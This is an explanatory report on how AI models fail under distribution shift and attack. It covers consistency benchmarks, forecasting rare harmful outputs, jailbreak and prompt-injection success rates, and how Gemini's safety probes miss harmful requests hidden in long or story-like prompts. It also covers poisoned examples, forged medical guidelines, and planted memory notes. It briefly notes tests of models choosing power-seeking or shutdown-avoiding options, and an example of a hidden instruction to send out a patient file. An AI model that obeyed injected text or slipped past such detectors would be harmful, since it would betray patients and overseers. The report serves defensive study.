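They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts. Both models answered 100 prompts for each pair of datasets, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the better answer. The table also gives the similarity between training and test prompts, measured by MAUVE, where 1 means two sets of text look alike. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

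| What changed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average share of comparisons that the shifted models lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model could lose that often with answers that were only slightly worse. For changes over time, the shifted models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage that tended to grow with the gap between training and use. Later prompts were longer and more specific about the format of the answer.

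Changes of user did much more harm than changes of date, even though the similarity scores were slightly higher between user groups than between dates. The design of the comparison may partly explain this. In the tests over time, the oracle trained on all prompts up to the test month, and much of its data therefore resembled that of the model it was compared with. In the other tests, it trained only on prompts from the group that supplied the test prompts. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so their oracle may have learned from near copies of the test prompts. One of the paper's sample prompts from Paris is in French, which suggests that language accounts for some of the difference between places.

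The results matter most for a small model fine-tuned for one group of customers. Among small models, size didn't help, as the 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

The largest models handle ordinary variation far better, but not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

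The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the versions of a question in a family, they averaged 86%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the worst of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Part of this fall comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, meets that standard only 89% of the time. The five best models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer every question but did not do so consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

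Like ImageNet-A, the exam involves search without intent. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to a person. The scores therefore don't show how often ordinary users see such mistakes. But the scores give a fair picture of consistency, which matters to anyone who wants to automate a task and can't check each result.

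### Rare failures at scale

A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces an unwanted behaviour. Even prompts that a model nearly always refuses often have an elicitation probability slightly above zero.

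Suppose a forbidden request can be worded in 100,000 ways, and one wording gets the forbidden answer half the time while the others never do. Someone who picks a wording at random succeeds on average once in 200,000 tries, but someone who knows the right wording succeeds once in two. These rates are the average and the maximum of the elicitation probabilities (each wording's chance of getting the answer), so one list of prompts yields both an average-case and a worst-case error.

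With a million requests a day in random wordings, ordinary users would get the forbidden answer about five times a day by chance. An attacker can get it deliberately by trying variations. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the share of harmful requests that succeed rises predictably with the number of variations tried.

A safety test on 1,000 of these wordings has only a 1% chance of including the bad one. Forecasting is possible because elicitation probabilities in real models usually rise gradually towards the worst prompt, so the worst prompts in a small test indicate how bad the worst prompt in a larger set will be. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

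$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they expect a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b$$

Developers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for the worst of 100,000. Developers can measure probabilities as small as $10^{-8}$ without waiting for the answer to appear, because they can read the probability of a particular text directly from the model.

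A test of the method used 100,000 model-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the test sizes tried. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

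The method also works without a hostile user. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that turn a model into an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. On average, the method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05.

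The forecasting method's main assumption is that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. New kinds of user can break that assumption, as the LENS results suggest. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewords the request can also break it, and Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who don't adapt. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while popular models receive billions of prompts a day.

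### What jailbreak results cover

Published jailbreak results depend heavily on what the test let the attacker do. A fixed set of known jailbreaks measures resistance to old attacks, but an attacker who can adapt to the model's answers is harder to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for static jailbreaks and for jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation.

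Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Less serious jailbreaks may still exist, as may any that the testing missed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the model's successor as having strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports a more specific figure for Fable 5, an earlier version. A new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against a known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a modified one. The protection it gives against the original technique also depends on why the remaining cases get through. If each attempt had an independent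 1% chance of success, an attacker could keep trying until the provider noticed and stepped in, but if the classifier misses only certain requests, repeating the others would not help.

Stricter safeguards also cause failures for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, including when they catch requests they are supposed to catch. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but its classifiers still block some harmless uses to keep a wider margin of safety.

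### Detectors and longer prompts

A defence against attackers is itself a model, so an ordinary change in its inputs can break it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes this problem in detectors that Google built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The detectors are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of Gemini, Google's chat model, as it processes a prompt. Running them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every prompt.

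The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{T}x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's internal activity at token $j$, and $w$ is the probe's weight vector. Suppose the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. A harmful request has 100 tokens that score 4 each, and each harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is 0.25 and the probe flags it. If the same request sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses it.

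Google's developers trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of computation. They then tested the probes on prompts containing whole codebases, which programmers ordinarily give to such models. The table compares four probes and a version of Gemini that reads and classifies each prompt. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that another model rewrote as stories.

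| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

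The probe that uses a weighted average can give suspicious tokens more weight, but it still missed most of the long attacks. The third probe uses only the highest scores, so harmless code can't dilute them. It caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Among hundreds of thousands of tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance, just as a few prompts among millions are likely to produce a rare failure. Averaging scores over ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average largely solved both problems, because a single odd token is no longer enough to flag a prompt.

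Length alone is an ordinary distribution shift, although Zhang and colleagues classify long prompts under adversarial robustness, together with jailbreaks. A hostile user working on a large program would have got past the first two probes without trying, and someone who knew about the weakness could have added the code on purpose.

The disguised attacks were a mild test, since the model that wrote the stories had one try at each and got no feedback. The probe that averages over ten tokens, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, still missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks and 26% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns. Passing the 8% of prompts that the probe classified least confidently to Gemini 2.5 Flash made the overall error rate lower than that of either detector alone, but the margins of error were wide.

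The ordinary shift to long prompts was easier to handle than the attacks. When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The retrained probe still missed 35.5% of the disguised attacks. The researchers report that none of their techniques significantly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

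## Examples, documents and tools supplied during use

The user's question is often a small part of what a model reads. A hospital using a chat model as a clinical assistant may add sample cases to every prompt, connect the model to a store of guidelines, let it query the patient database, and keep notes from earlier conversations. Xian and colleagues argue that in-context learning, instructions, retrieval and tools "blur the line between development and deployment stages" because they give new knowledge to a model already in use, and that each one gives attackers another way in.

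A conventional classifier computes $f_\theta(x)$, so once training has fixed the weights $\theta$, the same X-ray $x$ always gets the same score. A foundation model computes $f_\theta(x,C)$, where the context $C$ is everything else in its input. Changing $C$ can alter the answers to a whole class of questions, which used to require retraining.

### Examples in the prompt

Suppose a hospital wants to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. In the past, it would have had to train a classifier on thousands of labelled letters. With in-context learning, it puts a few labelled letters in the prompt, and the model learns the task from them. Accidental sorting errors can occur if someone mislabels one of these letters or takes them all from one clinic. An attacker who can edit the prompt can also cause errors by swapping the labels.

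Theory explains exactly how examples change the output, but only for simplified models. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the operation that combines information from different parts of the input, and the linear version omits a nonlinear step that most language models use. After training on many regression tasks, this network performs ridge regression on the $N$ examples in its prompt:

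$$\hat\beta=(X^{T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

The examples have inputs $X$ and answers $y$, and the network predicts $x^{T}\hat\beta$ for a new input $x$. So $\hat\beta$ serves the same purpose as a trained model's weights, but the network computes it again for every prompt. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the network relies on its pretraining instead of the examples.

With one input value per example, the formula becomes $\hat\beta=\sum x_iy_i/(\sum x_i^2+\lambda)$. If nine examples each have $x=1$ and $y=2$, and $\lambda=1$, then $\hat\beta$ is 18/10, or 1.8. If a typist enters one $y$ value as 12 by mistake, $\hat\beta$ rises to 2.8, and an attacker who makes the same change gets the same result. But the attacker can also choose a target for $\hat\beta$ and calculate the change needed to reach it. For example, changing that $y$ value to 34 makes $\hat\beta$ exactly 5.

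*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) demonstrated such attacks on linear transformers and on transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Adversarial training during either pretraining or fine-tuning made both much harder to attack. The paper also found that attacks designed for standard regression methods don't transfer well to transformers. This suggests that transformers may learn from examples differently, which is a reason for caution about applying the ridge formula to real language models.

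Zhang and colleagues then ask what happens when the tasks themselves shift. Each task has its own true weights, drawn from a distribution $Q_0$. An adversary may replace $Q_0$ with any distribution $Q$ within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$, as in distributionally robust optimisation. With high probability, the worst average loss is at most

$$L_{Q_0}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

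Here $L_{Q_0}$ is the loss without a shift, $d$ is the number of input values, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. The capacity $m$ is the number of dimensions in each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention. When the second term dominates, the shift the model can tolerate grows with $\sqrt m$, so quadrupling the capacity doubles the tolerable shift. More examples shrink the third term. The bound covers the worst distribution within $\rho$, so it also covers any accidental shift up to that size.

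The proof assumes linear attention, a single layer, Gaussian regression tasks and training that reaches the best possible weights. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They flipped some labels in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 44% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51% for the 1.5-billion model and 59% for the 3-billion model. With four examples, the 7-billion model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one.

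These results only weakly support the theory. When half the labels are wrong, they no longer indicate which answer is right, so a model that still scores above 70% must be using what it learned in pretraining. The labels in the main task were the words "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", which the models already understood. Larger models may therefore have resisted the bad examples partly by ignoring examples in general, which corresponds to a large $\lambda$. That would be a drawback whenever correct examples contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

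### One clinical assistant, two bad guidelines

Language models used to get all their medical knowledge from their training text. With retrieval augmentation, the system searches a document store for the passages most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt, which can keep the model up to date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) explains that without retrieval, a model may follow outdated standards, or apply US conventions in other countries because most of its medical training text is American.

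But the store can go out of date too. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the withdrawal of the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer (cancer of the lining of the urinary tract).

If the hospital still has the previous edition in its store, the search may return it when a doctor asks how to treat a patient with this cancer, and the assistant may then recommend the drug. The assistant could also recommend the drug if the hospital has deleted the old edition but someone who profits from the drug has planted a forged guideline that recommends it.

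| Step | Outdated guideline | Planted guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the store | Staff uploaded it when it was correct | Someone uploads a forgery or alters a page that the store copies |
| Search | It matches because it covers the right disease | Its author can word it to match likely questions |
| Prompt | The model reads the recommendation | Identical |
| Answer | The assistant recommends the drug and cites the guideline | Identical |
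| Clues for a checker | An old date, and a newer edition elsewhere | The author can invent a recent date and a publisher |
| After removal | The problem is over unless other copies remain | The author can plant a new version |

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often outdated documents lead models to wrong answers. It collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed, and counted only questions that a model got right without any document. An outdated document turned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. More knowledgeable models are also vulnerable. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83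 correct answers to medical questions.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on planted guidelines, using 500 invented patient cases. For each case, a model had to choose between an excerpt from an authentic guideline and a copy with one harmful alteration. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time. They chose it 61.7% of the time when the alteration removed a drug warning and 54.2% when it changed a dose, both worse than chance. When the copy was instead marked as an archived version, they chose it only 11.9% of the time.

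The models in that study evidently responded more to labels than to medical content. In about two-thirds of their errors, they described the excerpts as equivalent. They also picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time.

### Wrong, planted and irrelevant documents compared

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) directly compared real misleading web pages with planted ones in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They gave six models health questions, each with one document, and checked whether the answers agreed with the medical evidence. The table shows results for GPT-5 on neutrally worded questions.

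| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Real helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Real harmful page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page reworded by a model | 55.9% | 90.7% |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| False page written for the question | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The reworded pages did less damage than the real ones, so a planted page isn't necessarily worse than one already on the web. The pages written from scratch did far more damage, probably because they argued for the wrong answer to the exact question, whereas an ordinary misleading page may mention it only in passing. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on COVID-19 because developers had trained them harder against misinformation about it.

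The test supplied the documents by hand, so it doesn't show how often a search would find them. Some of the real pages may also be deliberate misinformation.

*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) studies errors that arise without an attacker. The researchers turned 14,042 multiple-choice questions into short reference articles and had a language model write 12 faulty versions of each. Five models then answered 700 of the questions using retrieved articles. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% with no articles, 98.6% with correct ones and about 27% with articles that gave a plausible wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with the wrong articles, at about 75%. Higher accuracy without articles did not guarantee resistance to wrong ones, since Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% without articles, compared with 78.6% for Opus, but fell to about 30% with the wrong ones.

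The faulty articles represent accidental errors, such as outdated or mistyped entries. But a model wrote them to sound authoritative while giving a wrong answer, as an attacker would, so the results apply about as well to planted documents.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant text does little harm, since replacing an article's content with filler lowered the models' scores by at most about five points. This evidence is doubtful. Llama scored about 94% with the filler articles and 42.3% with no articles, so most of the filler articles must still have revealed the answer. The test shows that models can find an answer among filler, but it doesn't show how they handle documents that don't contain one.

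Supplying correct documents alongside faulty ones helps models a great deal. When the search covered every version of every article, about 79% of the retrieved text was faulty, yet the five models scored between 75% and 95%. Amirshahi and colleagues likewise found that models could stay accurate if a helpful page accompanied a planted one, and that the order of the pages hardly mattered. Order mattered most in the study by Omar and colleagues, however, because the excerpts were nearly identical and a model that missed the one altered detail had little else to distinguish them.

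### Tool outputs

In conventional software, programmers decide in advance which database to query and what to do with the result, whereas a model that uses tools makes these choices itself as it reads each result. A faulty result can therefore lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong answer. For example, if a database returns the record of another patient with the same name, the model may order a drug that the right patient is allergic to.

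An attacker can exploit the same step by placing text where a tool will read it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes prompt injection as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. For example, a letter in a patient's file might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the file to an outside address. The attack is possible because the hospital's instructions and the letter reach the model as one stream of text.

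The same confusion can happen without an attacker. If a manager writes "delete all earlier versions" in a letter to a clerk, an AI assistant asked only to summarise the letter might delete them.

Developers and outside testers measure how often attackers can manipulate models through the material they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to redirect 13 models this way. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or unintended payments.

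Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of such attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of these attacks.

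The setting and the number of attempts can affect an attack's success as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Without safeguards, independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by the eighth, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

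Tests that hide commands in documents may be a poor measure of how a model handles hidden falsehoods, since a model that has learned to ignore such commands may still rely on a forged study. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that attacks on three commercial models led to unsafe treatment advice in 102 of 108 trials. One of the two attack methods used counterfeit studies and guidelines.

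### Stored memory

Xian and colleagues don't discuss stored memory, but it fits their argument well. An assistant with memory writes notes during one conversation and adds them to the prompt in later ones. Developers used to adapt a model to its users by fine-tuning it on the users' data, whereas memory adapts it continually without a training run.

The assistant might accidentally record in its memory that a patient has no allergies because an early conversation didn't mention any. The note then affects every later answer about that patient, even after someone has corrected the hospital's record. An attacker could get the same note into memory by planting a letter that the assistant reads once, and the error would remain even if the letter were later removed.

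As with poisoned training data, the failure may come months after its cause. Unlike poisoned weights, a note is readable text that someone can find and delete.

### Whether the stages are still distinct

One can object that development and deployment are still clearly separate. The weights stay fixed while the model processes its context, and inputs have always varied in deployment. An organisation can also control who has access to its systems. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, for example, gives the period after deployment its own threats and safeguards.

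The objection is correct about repairs. The hospital can delete a bad guideline in a minute and the next answer won't use it, while removing a false belief from the weights takes further training. The difference between documents and weights also matters for responsibility, because the hospital chooses the documents and the developer trained the model.

But fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour. A safety test before deployment covers the weights together with the examples, documents and tools of that day. If someone later adds a guideline that changes the answers for a whole disease, the old test no longer covers those answers. Whether access is really under control depends on who can write to each channel and who checks what they write. For the imagined hospital, the answers might look like this:

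| Channel | Who can write to it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, and anyone whose web page the developer collects | The developer, with filters and tests |
| Examples in the prompt | The hospital's software team, sometimes users | The software team, at setup |
| Retrieved documents | Staff with upload rights, or anyone if the search includes the web | A librarian for the store, nobody for the web |
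| Tool outputs | The tool's operator, and anyone who can send a letter or edit a record | Usually nobody before the model reads them |
| Memory | The model, based on anything it reads | The user, if the notes are visible |

Whether a model receives text during training or during use is a poor guide to how much scrutiny the text has had. A guideline store that someone vets carefully is closer to a controlled development process than training text from the open web is. Messages in an inbox that anyone can write to influence a model as training data does, but without the checks that training data goes through.

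### Defences and the accidents they miss

Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard can reduce accidental harm but still fail against attackers. Several defences for retrieved text protect against attackers but can fail to prevent accidental harm.

A source check accepts documents only from approved publishers. It would stop the forged guideline, as long as the forger can't imitate the publisher's signature, but it would accept the outdated one because that document is genuine. To catch the outdated guideline, the hospital also has to record when each guideline stopped applying, because a publication date isn't enough. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same historical document with two current dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt stated when the document had ceased to apply, Qwen2.5-72B switched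 to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47. Smaller models improved less.

Ranking newer documents higher in the search reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit nearly disappeared when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move the outdated document up the ranking. An attacker can falsify dates, so the reliability of date checks depends on how well the source is checked.

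Like access control over training data, permissions for uploading documents don't stop an employee's honest mistake. Restricting the assistant's actions protects against accidents as well as attacks. If a person must approve every file deletion, neither the manager's letter nor a planted one is enough to make the assistant delete files. But these restrictions don't stop the assistant from giving a doctor bad advice, because it needs no special permission to do that.

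Separating instructions from data means marking retrieved text as material to read and training the model not to obey commands in it. OpenAI trained Astra to do this through adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Such training could also prevent the accidental deletion. It can't help with an outdated dose or a missing warning, because neither involves a command to the model. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models chose the altered guideline 43.8% of the time when a command to prefer it was added, less often than when a drug warning was silently removed. The separation is also hard to define in medicine, because guidelines consist largely of instructions. The assistant has to pass on "reduce the dose in kidney disease" as advice while ignoring a command addressed to itself.

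Comparing several documents can expose a single bad one, whatever its origin. This works less well if the hospital's local protocols all copied the outdated guideline, or if an attacker plants several forgeries that agree with each other.

Developers could also train models to follow documents less readily. That would protect against both outdated and planted guidelines, but the models would reject some genuine updates. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, and a hospital needs them to do so when the document is right and the model's training is out of date.

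## How laws, standards and test plans draw the line

An outdated guideline and a forged one can each lead a clinical AI assistant to recommend the same wrong drug, but the EU's 2024 AI Act deals with the two failures in different paragraphs. The Act imposes its strictest technical duties on high-risk AI systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI that helps make decisions in areas such as university admission, credit and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

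### The two paragraphs of Article 15

On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in a system or its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, can respond with redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and the vaguer "model flaws".

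In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match paragraph 4 with natural robustness and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. They call this a heuristic because both legal terms are broader. Cybersecurity, for example, also includes protecting a model's weights from theft.

The division is fairly new. An EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper put it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found that Recital 27 of the final Act, an explanatory passage without binding force, still treats resistance to attempts to alter a system as part of technical robustness.

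Some failures fit neither paragraph well. A dishonest clinic that alters its own X-rays wants the wrong diagnosis, so the alteration is hardly an error or a fault. But the clinic is the system's deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and it is hard to call a deployer an unauthorised third party. A court could read "unauthorised" as describing the act instead of the person. That reading would also cover customers who jailbreak a chatbot, and Nolte and colleagues consider jailbreaking closer to cybersecurity.

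A single failure can fall under both paragraphs. If a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and accidentally weakens its refusals, that is a fault under paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 also applies if an outsider later exploits the weakness.

The Act also leaves open how to measure robustness. Providers have to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, but Article 15 has no matching rule for robustness. Developers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary and altered data, so a provider could pick the accuracy metric that makes its model look most robust. Nolte and colleagues call this "robustness hacking". It could easily happen with the CIFAR-10 results, where adversarial training beat ordinary training on average accuracy over all corruptions but did worse on mean corruption error.

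Article 15 regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring an assessment of each component, then an overall result that combines these assessments. They note that components can depend on each other, which could be a serious weakness of the method. In the mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues, most of the performance loss on one new scanner came from a mismatch between the classifier's scores and the threshold. Separate checks of the scores and the threshold could have missed this mismatch.

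Paragraph 4 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. The rule covers systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues point out that a system with fixed weights can have the same problem, as when a film recommender gradually changes its users' tastes. They think the general duty of accuracy may still require providers to address such cases.

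### A conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which predates the AI Act, defines cybersecurity as protecting networks, information systems and people from cyberthreats, meaning any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm them. That definition includes accidents, so if a power failure corrupts a hospital's patient database, the damage is a matter of cybersecurity under the 2019 law but of robustness under the AI Act.

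The difference matters because, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues argue that this seems to bring the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition into the AI Act, and that the result is ambiguous.

The practical harm may be limited, because the wider definition includes attacks and a certificate based on it can still cover what paragraph 5 requires. The main problem is probably duplicated work. Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity, so a provider whose certificate covers accidental data loss gets no credit for that under paragraph 4 and may have to prove it again.

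### Whether accidents face a stricter rule

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues infer that the Act may demand more for accidents than for attacks. They suggest this is because providers can mostly control the causes of accidents, whereas attackers are harder to control and keep adapting.

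The argument from control is only partly convincing. A provider cannot control an epidemic or when a hospital buys a new scanner, but it can test its model against known attacks before release. A better reason for the difference might be that providers can measure accident rates and keep lowering them, while no test can establish the worst an attacker could do.

The Act also limits what "as possible" requires. Article 8 ties the required level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 lets providers balance the requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider has to keep reassessing what level is appropriate.

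The wording could matter when the two kinds of robustness conflict. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, the CARD-Deck method beat a network with standard adversarial training on shifted images but failed under almost every attack. If these were high-risk systems, CARD-Deck would do better under paragraph 4 but could hardly count as resilient under paragraph 5. Article 15 gives no rule for choosing between the two systems.

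### What Article 55 asks of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and must carry out and document adversarial testing.

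Nolte and colleagues found no corresponding duty of natural robustness, so a provider doesn't have to show that a general-purpose model with systemic risk withstands distribution shifts or noisy data. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have neither duty. The Act doesn't explain the omission. Nolte and colleagues suspect it came from the political negotiations, since the first draft did not deal with general-purpose models at all.

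Even in its cybersecurity duty, the law doesn't cleanly separate accidents from attacks. Recital 115, which explains the duty, lists "accidental model leakage" alongside threats such as model theft and the circumvention of safety measures.

If a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, the system has to meet Article 15. The company is responsible for failures caused by typos or unfamiliar groups of patients, although the model's provider had no duty to test for them. The company may also lack the access to the model's weights needed to fix these failures.

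The English text requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for these models and an "appropriate" level for high-risk systems. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, so the English wording may not set a lower standard for the models.

### When the rules apply

Article 15 doesn't bind providers yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms the two dates:

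- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

An X-ray classifier that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device therefore falls under the later date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could keep using an old classifier after 2028 without Article 15 ever applying to it.

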